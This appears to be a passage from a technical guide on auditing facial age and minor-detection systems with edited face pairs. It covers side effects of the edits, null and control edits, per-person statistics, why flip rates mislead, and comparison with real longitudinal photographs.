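Some edits necessarily affect more than one attribute. A surgical mask hides a smile, for instance, and sunglasses count as glasses. The researchers therefore wrote a table stating, for each edit, which other attributes must be present, absent or unchanged, and which can be ignored. A tester can write a similar table for age, which might allow wrinkles and grey hair to change but require glasses, lipstick and expression to stay the same.

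Of the pairs, 26,733 passed validity and correctness, but only 11,821 of these also passed specificity. More than half the edits that passed the first two checks had changed something else on the list.

The check made a large difference to the results for beards but little difference for hair colour. Amazon's face recognition software failed to match 24% of the pairs in which an East Asian man gained a thick beard, compared with 67% without the specificity requirement. A tester who skipped the check would have blamed the beard for all of the failures in that 67%.

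Vision-language models did most of the checking, which made it much cheaper than human labelling. For most attributes, Ramesh and colleagues chose the best of three models for each group using only ten labelled faces. For East Asian women, the chosen model judged skin tone correctly in only 7 of 15 pairs, so pixel measurements are safer for that feature.

The researchers also surveyed 900 people about a sample of pairs. In 95% of the pairs, a majority judged that both images showed the same person. But only 63% of the accepted pairs met the requirements when the majority's answers about the attributes replaced the models' answers. This standard is strict, since disagreement about any one attribute could fail a pair, but the result means that people need to check a sample of the pairs that automatic checks accept. CounterFace's list of attributes also leaves out age, lighting, background and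 crop, so a pair could pass even if these differed between the two images.

### Repairs and their faults

The simplest repair for changes outside the face is a mask, which limits the edit to chosen pixels:

result = M × age edit + (1 − M) × null edit

The mask M is 1 on the face, 0 elsewhere and in between along a softened edge, so clothes and background are identical in both images. But a mask that follows the adult face also keeps its outline, and younger people have differently shaped heads. The edited image can therefore show a teenager's skin on a 45-year-old's jaw. Or-El and colleagues note that methods that ignore head shape give poor results on children.

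The mask therefore has to cover both the old outline and the new one. *Face Aging Effect Simulation using Hidden Factor Analysis Joint Sparse Representation* (2015) gives a simple way to predict the new one:

new outline = person's outline + (average outline at target age − average outline at present age)

Suppose the edge of a woman's jaw is 100 pixels from the middle of her face, and the average distance is 98 pixels for her age and 90 for 15-year-olds. Her predicted jaw edge is then at 100 + (90 − 98) = 92 pixels. The 8-pixel strip between the two positions shows jaw in the null edit and should show neck or background in the edit to age 15. Her jaw hid whatever was behind that strip in the original photo, so the editor has to invent it.

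Restoring the original background behind the whole head has the same gap, and loose hair makes it harder. Shen and colleagues show an edit in which the hair merged with the background, so there was no clean edge to cut along. The restored pixels should come from the null edit, because pixels from the camera photograph would put real grain around a generated face in one image but not in the other.

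Matching colours can undo part of the age change. If greying makes the hair 50 levels brighter and hair fills 20% of the picture, the average brightness rises by 0.2 × 50 = 10 levels. A program that restores the average by subtracting 10 from every pixel then darkens a face whose brightness was already right. The tester should calculate the correction from the wall or clothing and apply it to the whole picture. Matching sharpness can also undo the age change, because blurring an older face until its skin is as smooth as a younger one's removes the wrinkles. The tester should instead match the sharpness of a collar or a patterned background.

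With StyleGAN, the tester can also apply the age step to only some of the generator's layers. Shen and colleagues found that layers 8 to 17 mostly control texture, such as skin colour and background. Moving only those layers raised the age score by 0.04, compared with 0.54 for all layers, so leaving them out protects colour and barely weakens the age edit. Glasses depend almost entirely on layers 0 to 3. Restricting the age step to layers 4 to 7 might therefore avoid adding glasses, but it would weaken the edit and probably leave the head shape too adult.

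Sending both images through the same generator is the most widely useful fix. For its GAN edits, CounterFace replaced each source face with the generator's own reconstruction, so both images in the pair shared any loss from inversion. This method doesn't remove traces that grow with the size of the edit, and it measures the detector's response to generated pictures, which may differ from its response to photographs.

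Some side effects will remain even after every repair. The tester can discard the worst pairs, report how many and from which groups, and use the measurements from the remaining pairs to statistically adjust the detector's results.

| Side effect | Part of ageing? | Measurement | Repair and its main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoother or rougher skin | Yes, unless the whole picture changes | Fine texture of cheek and collar | Match sharpness on the collar; matching on skin removes wrinkles |
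| Grey or thinning hair | Yes | Hair colour and hairline | Keep if specified; colour matching may darken the face |
| Haircut or beard | Haircut no; beard depends on the specification | Hair area; beard classifier | Clean-shaven sources; stubble may remain |
| Glasses | No | Classifier tested at all ages | Orthogonalise or limit layers; may fail or weaken the edit |
| Perceived sex | No, though it is less clear in children | Human viewers | Orthogonalise; may change unlabelled features |
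| Expression | No | Smile classifier; corners of the mouth | Discard the pair; may unbalance the sample |
| Clothing and background | No | Pixel difference outside the head | Mask; can block the change in head shape |
| Light and colour | No | Brightness of wall, clothes and both cheeks | Match on the wall or clothes; fails if the editor redrew them |
| Head size and crop | Proportions yes; position no | Eye distance, jaw width, head height | Align without stretching; crop may still shift |
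| Resolution | No | Image size and compression | Save both images alike; may discard detail |
| Generator traces | No | Classifier on background patches | Same generator for both; large edits leave more traces |

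## Measuring the detector's response to age

Some side effects of an age edit usually remain after masking and colour matching. The tester therefore has to measure how much the detector responds to each side effect, by running the detector on several versions of each person's image and comparing the outputs person by person.

### The images to make of each person

Thirteen images of each person are enough for the main comparisons in a test near the age boundary that uses photographs of adults in their twenties as sources.

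| Image | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 1 | Shows the effect of reconstruction when compared with a null edit |
| Null edit | 2 | Baseline for all other edits, and a measure of chance variation |
| Age edits to 13, 15, 17, 19, 21, 23 and 25 | 7 | Response to age |
| Null edit with smoother skin, and one with softer light | 2 | Response to one side effect at a time |
| Edit to 17 with the adult's skin texture put back | 1 | Shows whether the effects add up |

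A null edit isn't meant to change anything, so any response to it comes from the editing process. That response can be tiny. In *PRISM* (2025), a classifier scored medical images and their reconstructions nearly the same.

The effect of the editing process itself can also be large. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used an editing model to remove one object from each of 500 pictures, and then to reproduce the original pictures unchanged (a null edit). Qwen3.5-9B, a vision-language model, labelled a sentence about each picture as true, false or undetermined. Removing the object changed 9.4% of the answers, and the null edit changed 3.6%. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the figures were 13.8% and 8.0%. Without the null edit for comparison, the 13.8% would have overstated the effect of removing the objects.

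The second null edit measures noise, the variation in a detector's output between equally good pictures of one person. Running the same file twice usually doesn't reveal this noise. In *Biases in human perception of facial age are present and more exaggerated*, Ganel, Sofer and Goodale (2022) tested 21 age estimators and uploaded some photographs twice to a sample of them, and the outputs were identical every time.

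Age estimates differ between pictures of the same person. In 2014, NIST found that giving an algorithm four photographs of a person taken within a year, instead of one, cut the mean absolute error by about a year. Hanaoka (2025), in *FATE*, describes a newer NIST collection for studying such effects. It contains 434,230 video frames of 482 people facing the camera and 26,056 frames of 29 people turning their heads.

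A diffusion editor produces different null edits from different seeds. A GAN returns the same picture every time, so the tester can shift the crop by a few pixels instead, though this captures only part of the noise. If the difference between the detector's two outputs has a standard deviation of 2.1 years across people, the noise in a single image has a standard deviation of 2.1/√2 = 1.5 years.

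Editing a face to several target ages shows how the detector's response varies with age. A detector might respond well between 25 and 19 but hardly at all below that, and a single edit to 17 would not reveal this. Small edits also expose faults in the process. If a man looks 24 in the null edit and 23 in the smallest age edit, but the detector's estimate falls by four years, the detector is probably responding to something that appears whenever the editor makes any change.

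Liang and colleagues used a series of this kind, with two younger and two older versions of each invented face, and similar series for pose and expression. The face recognition models they tested responded more to pose and expression than to age and lighting. That ranking depends on how much each series changed the face, because there is no common scale for comparing years of age with degrees of head rotation.

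### Control edits and how people see them

A control edit reproduces one side effect of the age edit without its other changes. To make a control for skin texture, the tester measures the fine texture of the cheek in the age edit, then smooths the skin in the null edit until it matches. To make a control for light, the tester measures the light on the wall behind the head in the age edit, then adjusts the light in the null edit to match.

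Psychologists have long used such edits to find out which cues people rely on. *Aspects of Facial Contrast Decrease with Age* describes an experiment with photographs of 30 women aged 23 to 59. The researchers used photo-editing software to strengthen or weaken the contrast between the surrounding skin and the eyes, eyebrows and lips, without changing the skin.

People have to rate the control edits too, because changing one cue can make a face look older or younger. In *Facial radiance influences facial attractiveness and affective impressions of faces*, viewers estimated one woman's age from pictures that differed only in how her skin shone. She looked youngest when her whole face had a healthy glow. A detector that gave a lower estimate for that picture would match the viewers' judgment, so the tester should count only the difference between the detector's response and the raters'.

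In their main experiment, Ganel and colleagues compared unedited neutral and smiling photographs of the same people. Smiling made young adults look 1.1 years older to human viewers, probably because it wrinkles the skin around the eyes. It raised the 21 programs' estimates by 2.4 years on average, an excess of 1.3 years over the change in the human viewers' estimates.

Individual programs varied widely around the average. When young women smiled, Face++'s mean estimate of their age rose from 30.3 to 41.1, while EyeFace's fell from 28.0 to 26.2. The researchers collected these results between 2020 and 2022, so current versions may behave differently.

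### Comparing images of the same person

Comparing each person's edited images with their own null edit removes most of the differences between people. In an invented test, people's stable scores (the detector's average estimate for each person over many pictures) have a standard deviation of 2 years, and each picture adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 years.

difference between two images of one person: √(1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.1 years

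difference between images of two people: √(2 × (2² + 1.5²)) = 3.5 years

If everyone responds equally to the edit, 100 people shown in both versions give the same precision as two separate groups of 278.

The tester can then plot the detector's output against the age that raters gave each image, with a line joining the images of each person. A simple model for the plot is

output = person's own level + b × rated age + noise

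where b is the number of years by which the output changes for each year of apparent age. Suppose two men each look 15, 18 and 21 in their edited pictures. The detector's estimates are 17, 19 and 21 for one and 21, 23 and 25 for the other. Both men have a slope of 4/6 = 0.67, although the second man's estimates are four years higher throughout.

A slope somewhat below 1 is common, because many detectors give estimates too close to the middle of the age range. *A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs* (Ganel, Mazuz and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source estimators on real portraits of adults. On average, MiVOLO v2 overestimated the age of the youngest third of the people by 1.7 years and underestimated the age of the oldest third by 1.4, while DeepFace overestimated by 4.4 years and underestimated by 21.0. The average ages of the two groups were about 46 years apart,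 so for each year of real age, the estimates rose by roughly 0.94 years for MiVOLO v2 and 0.45 for DeepFace.

Errors in the ratings also flatten the slope:

measured slope = true slope × V / (V + E)

Here V is the variance in apparent age among one person's images, and E is the variance of the error in their average ratings. Suppose V is 9 and individual ratings of a face have a standard deviation of 4 years. With nine raters, E is 16/9, or about 1.8, and a true slope of 1 appears as 0.84. With 25 raters, it appears as 0.93. The tester can largely avoid this underestimate by averaging the outputs and ratings over all people at each target age before fitting the line, because most of the rating errors cancel out.

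If a detector returns only a label, the tester can plot the share of images labelled "minor" at each rated age. This share may fall gradually between 17 and 22 even if each person's label changes at one exact age, because that age varies from person to person. The tester can check whether this is the cause by looking at each person's labels separately.

Confidence intervals should treat people, not images, as the sample. One hundred people with 13 images each give 1,300 images, but images of the same person tend to share the same errors. For an overall average, the equivalent number of independent images is

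n × k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where n is the number of people, k the number of images of each, and r the correlation between outputs for two images of one person after allowing for their ages. With r = 0.64, the 1,300 images are worth about 150.

The tester can avoid the formula by repeatedly resampling the people in the test at random, as Mi and colleagues did with their participants, and keeping all 13 images of each person drawn. The middle 95% of the results gives the confidence interval. One collection in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* had 2,466 test items from only 561 photographs, so the researchers repeated their main analysis with photographs as the unit and reached the same main conclusion.

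### A worked example

Suppose a tester runs a detector on 100 adults in their early twenties and gets these invented averages.

| Version | Detector's estimate | Raters' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 25.0 | 24.3 |
| Null edit | 23.2 | 24.0 |
| Null edit with smoother skin | 21.1 | 23.5 |
| Full edit to 17 | 15.8 | 16.6 |

The raw change in the detector's age estimate from the photograph to the full edit is 25.0 − 15.8 = 9.2 years. Reconstruction accounts for 25.0 − 23.2 = 1.8 of these years. Raters saw the reconstructed faces as only 0.3 years younger than the photographs, so most of the 1.8 years is the detector's response to traces of the generator that people hardly notice.

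The remaining 23.2 − 15.8 = 7.4 years are the detector's response to the full edit. Raters also saw a change of 24.0 − 16.6 = 7.4 years. A tester who stopped here would report a slope of 1 and conclude that the detector responds to age as people do.

The control edit, which only smoothed the skin, lowered the detector's estimate by 23.2 − 21.1 = 2.1 years but made the faces look just 0.5 years younger to raters. The detector's response to smoothing was therefore 1.6 years too large. If the effects add up, the other changes in the full edit lowered the detector's estimate by 7.4 − 2.1 = 5.3 years and the raters' by 7.4 − 0.5 = 6.9 years, so the detector's response to those changes was 1.6 years too small. These errors cancel out in the full edit, where both estimates fell by 7.4 years.

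These effects may not cancel out when the detector is in use. A phone filter that smooths an adult's skin could lower the adult's estimated age by two years, and rough skin could raise a teenager's.

The difference of 1.6 years is a better figure to report than the ratio 2.1/0.5 = 4.2, because it is less sensitive to error in the raters' average change of 0.5 years. If the true average were 0.8 years rather than 0.3, the ratio would fall from 7 to 2.6, but the difference would fall only from 1.8 to 1.3 years. If the excess response varies between people with a standard deviation of 3 years, the standard error of the mean is 3/√100 = 0.3, which gives a 95% interval of 1.0 to 2.2 years.

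The tester should choose the main comparisons before seeing any outputs. With five independent control edits, each tested at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one gives a false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

### Testing whether the effects add up

The figure of 5.3 years assumes that smoothing lowers the estimate by the same amount on a young face as on an adult one. The last image in the design tests this. The tester takes the full edit and puts the adult's skin texture back, which completes a two-by-two comparison:

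| | Adult skin texture | Smooth skin |
|---|---|---|
| Null edit | 23.2 | 21.1 |
| Edit to 17 | 19.0 | 15.8 |

If the effects were additive, the edit to 17 with adult skin would get an estimate of 15.8 + 2.1 = 17.9. In this example it gets 19.0, so smoothing lowers the estimate by 3.2 years on the younger face, compared with 2.1 on the adult one. The tester should report that smoothing accounts for between 2.1 and 3.2 of the 7.4 years, depending on the face.

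This check needs twice as many people as a simple comparison of two images to reach the same precision. It combines four noisy outputs, so with noise of 1.5 years per image its standard deviation is √4 × 1.5 = 3.0 years, compared with 2.1 years for the difference between two images. Raters should also see the new image, because adult skin on a teenager's face may look so odd that the detector's output means little.

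Subtracting the null edit involves a similar assumption, that a large edit leaves no more traces of the generator than a null edit does. To check this, the tester can edit the face to 17 and then back to its starting age. Suppose raters still see a 24-year-old, but the detector estimates 22.0 instead of the 23.2 it gave after the null edit. The two large edits have then lowered the estimate by 1.2 years through changes that people don't see as age. An unchanged estimate is weaker evidence for the assumption, because an editor trained to reverse its own edits may remove the traces when it restores the starting age.

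### Why flip rates mislead

The flip rate is the share of images whose label changes between "minor" and "adult" after an edit. It is easy to understand, and it may be the only measure available for a detector that returns just a label. But it doesn't measure how much the estimated age changes. With a threshold of 18, a drop from 30 to 19 leaves the label unchanged, while a drop from 18.1 to 17.9 flips it.

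Flips also happen when an edit has no effect at all. Take the invented detector again, with noise of 1.5 years per image, and a group of people whose stable scores follow a normal distribution around 18 with a standard deviation of 2. The tester shows it two equally good images of each person. Each output has a variance of 2² + 1.5² = 6.25, of which the two images share 2² = 4, so the correlation between the outputs is

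r = 4 / 6.25 = 0.64

For two normally distributed scores centred on the threshold, the chance that they fall on opposite sides of it is

arccos(r) / π = arccos(0.64) / π = 0.28

The formula gives sensible results at the extremes. With a correlation of 1 the labels never differ, and with a correlation of 0 they differ half the time, as two coin tosses would.

So of 1,000 people, the detector labels 500 as minors from the first image. On the second image, about 140 of those 500 flip to "adult", and about 140 of the other 500 flip to "minor". The average estimate and the number of people labelled as minors stay the same. A study that reported only the flips from minor to adult would give a rate of 28% for an edit that had no effect.

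The cause is regression to the mean. Many of the people first labelled as minors had negative noise in their first image. Their second image has new noise, which averages zero, so their estimates tend to rise. In this example, the group's average estimate rises from 16.0 to 16.7 without any edit.

The rate depends heavily on who is in the test as well as on the detector:

| Spread of stable scores | Noise per image | Correlation | Flips with no effect |
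|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.5 years | 0.94 | 11% |
| 2 years | 1.5 years | 0.64 | 28% |
| 2 years | 3 years | 0.31 | 40% |
| 5 years | 1.5 years | 0.92 | 13% |

The second and fourth rows describe the same detector. Its flip rate falls by more than half when the test includes more people who look far from 18.

Shen and colleagues reported that, depending on the detector, 29 to 49% of images first labelled "minor" were labelled "adult" after an edit that changed the average age estimate by only 0.05 years. Noise alone could produce many of these label changes, so interpreting the result requires comparing it with a null edit.

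A tester who wants to report flips can avoid most of these problems by using both null edits. The tester groups people by whether the detector labels them "minor" or "adult" in the first null edit, then counts how many in each group get a different label in the second null edit and in the full edit. If 28% of the "minor" group flip in the second null edit and 31% in the full edit, the full edit has added about three percentage points to the flip rate. The report should give flips in both directions, along with the average change in estimated age.

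### The transects study

Balakrishnan and colleagues carried out the best-known test of this general kind. They studied gender classifiers, but their design and its weaknesses carry over well to age estimators. They wanted to know why an earlier audit had found such high error rates for dark-skinned women. That audit used the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of portraits of politicians from Scandinavian and African countries. The benchmark's developers suspected that the classifiers responded badly to the combination of gender and skin colour.

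Photographs alone can't show whether skin colour itself causes a classifier's errors, because skin colour is correlated with other features. For example, almost none of the light-skinned women in the benchmark had short hair. A classifier that mistakes short-haired women for men would therefore make more errors on dark-skinned women even if it ignored skin colour.

The researchers used StyleGAN2 to generate 8,000 images of faces in 1,000 sets of eight, which they called transects. Each transect had one face for every combination of two skin colours, two hair lengths and two genders, and the faces were otherwise meant to match.

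The researchers had five people rate every image on eight scales: gender, facial hair, skin colour, age, make-up, smiling, hair length and how fake the picture looked. They used these ratings, not the generator's settings, as the true values, in case an edit hadn't worked. In one set, the generator was supposed to produce a woman but the raters saw a man, so the researchers counted the face as a man's. They also had people rate the 5,000 random faces used to learn the editing directions, because an automatic classifier might have passed on its own biases. At 1.2 cents per rating, the 520,000 ratings cost about $6,200.

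The researchers then removed faces that looked fake or whose gender, skin colour or hair length was unclear, which left 5,713. They also removed children and teenagers, since the politicians were all adults, and kept 5,335.

They tested two classifiers of their own, trained on different collections of photographs. On the politicians' portraits, both did much worse on dark-skinned women, as the commercial systems in the earlier audit had. On the generated faces, changing the skin colour made no consistent difference to the error rate when gender and hair length stayed the same. The classifiers made more errors on women with short hair than on women with longer hair, whatever their skin colour.

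Some unwanted differences remained between the matched faces, so the researchers also fitted a logistic regression to predict the classifier's error from 17 yes-or-no variables describing the rated attributes. Each coefficient estimates the effect of one variable with the others held constant. Facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age all had clear effects, while the effect of skin colour was negligible.

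The results from the portraits suggest adding dark-skinned women to the training data, while those from the generated faces suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin colour, as well as more children and teenagers.

The result applies to the two classifiers in the study. The researchers left out commercial systems because they can change without notice, so the experiment doesn't show why those systems failed in the original audit. Editing a man's hair to make it longer also often added a beard, which may be why long hair didn't increase the errors for men. The researchers could adjust for beards because people had rated them, but not for the earrings that appeared on some of the women.

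Someone testing a minor detector can copy the human ratings and the matched sets almost unchanged. The regression needs more care, because age affects many of the other attributes that people rate.

### Which side effects to adjust for

Balakrishnan and colleagues state three conditions under which a regression coefficient measures a causal effect. The model's formula must fit the data reasonably well, the model must include every relevant attribute, and it must leave out any attribute that the tested one influences. They warn that attributes of this last kind can "explain away" the effect if they are included.

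Skin texture breaks the last condition in a test of age. In the worked example, the full edit lowers the detector's estimate by 7.4 years. Suppose that both the full edit and the smoothing control reduce the measured texture of the cheek by 3 units. The control edit then implies that each unit is worth 2.1/3 = 0.7 years. A regression that includes cheek texture gives

adjusted effect of age = 7.4 − 3 × 0.7 = 5.3 years

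Raters saw a change of 7.4 years, so the slope falls from 1.0 to 5.3/7.4 = 0.72. This slope leaves out part of the effect of age, which can make the detector seem to respond weakly. Young people have smoother skin, and holding texture constant removes the part of the effect that reaches the detector through the skin.

The adjusted figure is correct, but it measures only how the detector would respond if the face became younger and the skin did not. If the specification counts skin as part of ageing, the main result is 7.4 years, and the tester reports the response to smoothing separately.

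Blur across the whole picture can be adjusted for because it isn't part of ageing. Adjusting for the texture of a collar removes the effect of this blur but keeps the effect of changes in the skin. It also makes sense to adjust for glasses, the brightness of the wall and the crop, but not for jaw shape or greying, which are part of ageing.

Boys look less clearly male than men do, so adjusting for how confident raters are about a face's sex would remove some of the normal effect of youth. It is safer to discard the pairs in which raters clearly see the two faces as different sexes and leave the rest unadjusted.

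Adjustment also needs images in which the side effect and age vary separately. If every edit that takes 7.4 years off a face also removes 3 units of texture, and the detector's estimate falls by about 7.4 years, the data fit a slope of 1.0 for age with no effect of texture. They fit equally well with a slope of 0.72 for age and an effect of 0.7 years per unit of texture, because 0.72 × 7.4 + 0.7 × 3 is also about 7.4. More edits of this kind can't separate the two explanations, but the control edits can, because they change only the texture.

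The regression can also fail because an attribute has different effects at different ages. In the transects study, the gap in error rates between men and women was fairly steady for young and middle-aged adults but changed for children, teenagers and elderly people. One classifier often labelled young boys as female. Partly for this reason, the researchers left children and teenagers out of their regression. A tester of minor detectors can't exclude them, so the tester should either let each side effect differ above and below 18 in the model or analyse the two age ranges separately.

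## Comparing the result with real photographs

A detector can track the age of edited faces closely and still respond differently to real photographs. Developers train detectors mainly on photographs, and accuracy can fall sharply when the type of image changes. *Underage Detection through a Multi-Task and MultiAge Approach for Screening Minors* (Gaul, Fidalgo and colleagues, 2025) reports that an age estimator trained on mugshots had an average error of 3.2 years on other mugshots but 9.4 years on the more varied photographs in UTKFace. Edited faces are also an unfamiliar type of image, and the edits may differ from real ageing.

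The tester can check the result by running the detector on real photographs of the same people at different ages. The slope of the detector's estimate against apparent age should be similar for edited and real faces.

### Comparing the two slopes

Raters should judge the real photographs under the same conditions as the edited faces, so that the tester can fit both slopes in the same way. Both sets should cover the same ages, because a slope measured across ages 5 to 40 gives little information about the years from 15 to 21.

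Neither slope has to equal 1. The slope across people equals the correlation between estimates and true ages, multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* reports that the variance of its model's estimates was 90 to 96% of the variance of the true ages on every collection. At 90%, with a correlation of 0.9, the slope would be 0.9 × √0.90 = 0.85, though slopes within one person may differ.

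The two slopes contain different errors. Someone who is six years older in a second photograph was also six years further on in time, perhaps with a better camera and different clothes. If the effects add up,

slope from real photographs = a + c

slope from edited faces = a + e

Here a is the response to one year of facial ageing, c is the response to everything else that changes between photographs taken a year apart, and e is the response to the editor's side effects per year of age edited. Photographing more people doesn't separate a from c, because age and date rise together for every person, and comparing each person only with themselves removes differences in birth year. A good edit removes c by keeping the camera, clothes and date the same, but it introduces e, which is absent from real photographs because they have never passed through an editor.

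A detector may respond more or less strongly to age in generated images than in real photographs. The tester can check this by putting the real photographs through the null edit, which keeps the real age differences but adds the generator's traces. Suppose the slope of the detector's output against age falls from 0.8 to 0.5 after the null edit, while raters see the same ages. The detector then responds less to age in generated images, so edited faces would understate its response to age in real photographs.

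### Four possible results

| Edited faces | Real photographs | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep slope | Steep slope | The detector responds to facial ageing | Control edits, in case both sets share a cue such as glasses |
| Flat slope | Flat slope | The detector hardly responds to ageing in this range | Human ratings, in case the faces barely changed |
| Steep slope | Flat slope | The detector responds to side effects of the edit, or poor image quality hides its response to real ageing | Match the quality of the real photographs |
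| Flat slope | Steep slope | The detector relies on something the edit preserved, such as clothes or head shape | Put the real heads on one plain background |

Flat slopes for both the edited faces and the real photographs are a serious result, because real photographs contain the other cues that accompany age as well as the face itself. The main alternative explanation is that two effects cancel out, such as a younger face lowering the estimate while a blurrier picture raises it.

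Blur could also explain why the slope is steeper for edited faces than for real photographs. Suppose the slope for edited faces is 0.8, but the average estimate for real photographs rises only from 18.1 at a rated age of 16 to 21.1 at a rated age of 22, a slope of 0.5. The earlier photographs are blurrier, so the tester blurs the later ones to match. If the average estimate for the later photographs rises to 22.6, the slope becomes (22.6 − 18.1)/6 = 0.75, and the difference in sharpness explains most of the gap between the two slopes. If the slope stays at 0.5, side effects of the edit become a more likely explanation.

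If the slope is 0.2 for the edited faces and 0.8 for the real photographs, the tester can cut out the heads from the real photographs, place them on the same background and save them at the same resolution. If the slope for the real photographs then falls to 0.3, the detector relies mostly on clothes, background or image size. If it stays at 0.8, the detector uses something in the head that the edit failed to change, such as the haircut or the jaw.

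### Collections of people photographed over time

A test near the age boundary needs people photographed both before and after they turned 18. The table combines the eight collections compared in *Mitigating Longitudinal Performance Degradation in Child Face Recognition Using Synthetic Data* with others listed in *Child Face Age-Progression via Deep Feature Aging* (Deb, Aggarwal and Jain, 2020). A dash means neither paper gives the information.

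| Collection | People | Images | Ages | Time between photographs | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FG-NET | 82 | 1,002 | 0–69 | – | Public |
| AgeDB | 568 | 16,488 | 1–101 | Varied | Public |
| MORPH-II | 13,000 | About 55,000 | 16–77 | 0–5 years | Public |
| CACD | 2,000 | 163,446 | 16–62 | – | Public |
| ITWCC | 745 | 7,990 | 0–32 | – | Withheld |
| CFA | 9,196 | 25,180 | 2–20 | – | Withheld |
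| CLF | 919 | 3,682 | 2–18 | 2–4 years | Withheld |
| ECLF | 7,473 | 26,258 | 2–18 | 1 year | – |
| YFA | 330 | 3,831 | 3–18 | 6 months | – |
| NITL | 314 | 3,144 | 0–4 | 6 months | – |
| CMBD | 141 | 2,590 | 1½–4 | Months | – |

The access column dates from 2020, except for the entry on AgeDB, which Gaul and colleagues describe as public in 2025. Testers should check the current terms. Deb and colleagues say that privacy concerns make it extremely difficult for researchers to publish children's photographs. *Facial Age Estimation* says that researchers still need to assess which collections that follow people over time are available.

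Few of these collections suit a test near 18. NITL and CMBD stop at age 4, and CLF, ECLF and YFA stop at 18. MORPH-II and CACD start at 16. Gaul and colleagues also left CACD out of their final model's training data because its age labels are unreliable. ITWCC and CFA cover both sides of 18 but are withheld. That leaves AgeDB and FG-NET, which has only 82 people but an average of 12 photographs of each. The CAF dataset of 520 people is another candidate if its owners grant access.

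With parental consent, YFA's researchers photographed children in school classrooms every six months, using consistent camera settings and steady indoor light. These consistent conditions keep c small, so a tester could compare YFA's slope with the slope from edits over the same ages. The comparison would mostly cover younger children. The table in the 2026 study gives ages of 3 to 18 and a collection period of eight years, but its text describes children mainly aged 4 to 14, followed for about three years. According to Singh, 8-year-olds are the largest group.

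For a boundary test, the best source of real photographs is probably the volunteers whose faces the tester edits. Adults in their early twenties can supply ordinary portraits from their mid-teens and consent to the use of those portraits. The tester can then compare a volunteer's face edited to age 16 with a real photograph of that person at 16.

### What else changes between the photographs

Deb and colleagues note that photographs of a person at two ages generally differ in noise, quality and pose. Hairstyles and make-up also change with fashion. The differences in quality can be large, as in FG-NET. Gaul and colleagues selected the blurriest 8% of a test collection of about 39,000 images, and 296 of these came from FG-NET, roughly 30% of that dataset. About 18% of FG-NET's images were among the 4% with the weakest colours. If the childhood pictures are the blurred or faded ones, a detector's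 response to quality will distort the slope.

Gaul and colleagues selected 20,560 difficult images to build a test set called ASWIFT-20k. It contains faces turned more than 45 degrees, strong expressions, and pictures with extreme sharpness, contrast, brightness or colour. They used it to test a detector that estimates age and also gives a yes-or-no answer for each of the ages 12, 15, 18 and 21.

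They set the under-18 threshold so that the detector found 99% of the minors in the 39,000-image collection, then used the same threshold on ASWIFT-20k. For comparison, they did the same with a plain age estimator, whose threshold had to be set at 32 instead of 18 to find 99% of the minors.

| Test set | Detector | Minors found | Flagged people who were minors | Average age error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
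| 39,000 images | Plain estimator | 99.0% | 45% | 4.2 years |
| 39,000 images | New detector | 99% | 56% | 4.1 years |
| ASWIFT-20k | Plain estimator | 98.1% | 38% | 4.8 years |
| ASWIFT-20k | New detector | 99% | 51% | 4.5 years |

The new detector still found nearly all the minors in the difficult images. Across both test sets, it found 97% of the minors in blurry images and 93% in images with weak colours, compared with 99% overall. The lower rate for weak colours matters for old photographs, which may have faded.

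These figures don't prove that weak colour caused the errors, because Gaul and colleagues warn that their groups of images also differ in other ways. In images with the head turned far to one side, 92% of the people flagged were minors, compared with 31% in blurry images. But most of the strongly turned faces in ASWIFT-20k came from a collection of children's portraits, so a flagged face was likely to be a child's whatever the detector did. In a fairer comparison, among people of similar age, the error hardly changed as the head turned. To measure the effect of colour, a tester can fade a photograph by known amounts and compare the detector's outputs.

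*Assessing the Influencing Factors on the Accuracy of Underage Facial Age Estimation* (Anda, Becker and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study with similar limits, tested two commercial services on more than 21,800 images of minors. Microsoft Azure's average error was 2.1 years and Amazon Rekognition's was 4.1, although Azure had an advantage because its estimates had helped to validate the dataset. The researchers then calculated, separately for each age, how strongly the size of the error correlated with image quality, expression, facial hair and other attributes.

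The study found only weak correlations for Amazon. Azure's strong correlations came almost entirely from images with errors above five years, at ages between 1 and 10. Among one-year-olds, underexposure, moderate noise, moustaches, beards and sideburns all had the same correlation of 0.81 with the error. The identical values suggest that a few unusual pictures produced all five correlations, and the "beards" were typically food around the child's mouth. The study found no strong correlation at ages 11 to 18, but comparing different children can miss an effect that would appear if one child's photograph were made darker or blurrier. Both services may have changed since 2020.

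### How steady estimates are for one person

In a study published by NIST, Hanaoka and colleagues tested 33 age-estimation algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, taken at ages 20 to 21, 28 to 34 and 42 to 43. Kalina held the camera in much the same way each time. He was usually only a day older from one photograph to the next, but the estimate changed by an average of 0.95 to 3.10 years, depending on the algorithm. The algorithm whose estimates changed least also had the largest average error, 10.8 years.

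The real photographs also have confounds. Those from 2001 measure 640 by 480 pixels, and the later ones measure 2,816 by 2,112. Kalina also grew a heavier beard, and his hair, the lighting and the background varied. He is an adult in all the photographs, so they can't be used to test how consistent the algorithms are around age 18.

They do help a tester decide how far apart the photographs should be. The median algorithm's estimate changed by 1.6 years between photographs. If the noise in each picture is independent and follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average change is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ, so σ is about 1.4 years. For two photographs taken g years apart, the noise in one person's slope then has a standard deviation of

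√2 × σ / g

With a four-year gap between photographs, the slope measured for one person has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the average slope for 100 people has a margin of error of about 0.10. With a one-year gap, the margin is 0.39, too wide to distinguish a steep slope from a fairly flat one. Photographs from different cameras are likely to vary more than Kalina's, so the tester should use several pictures at each age where possible.

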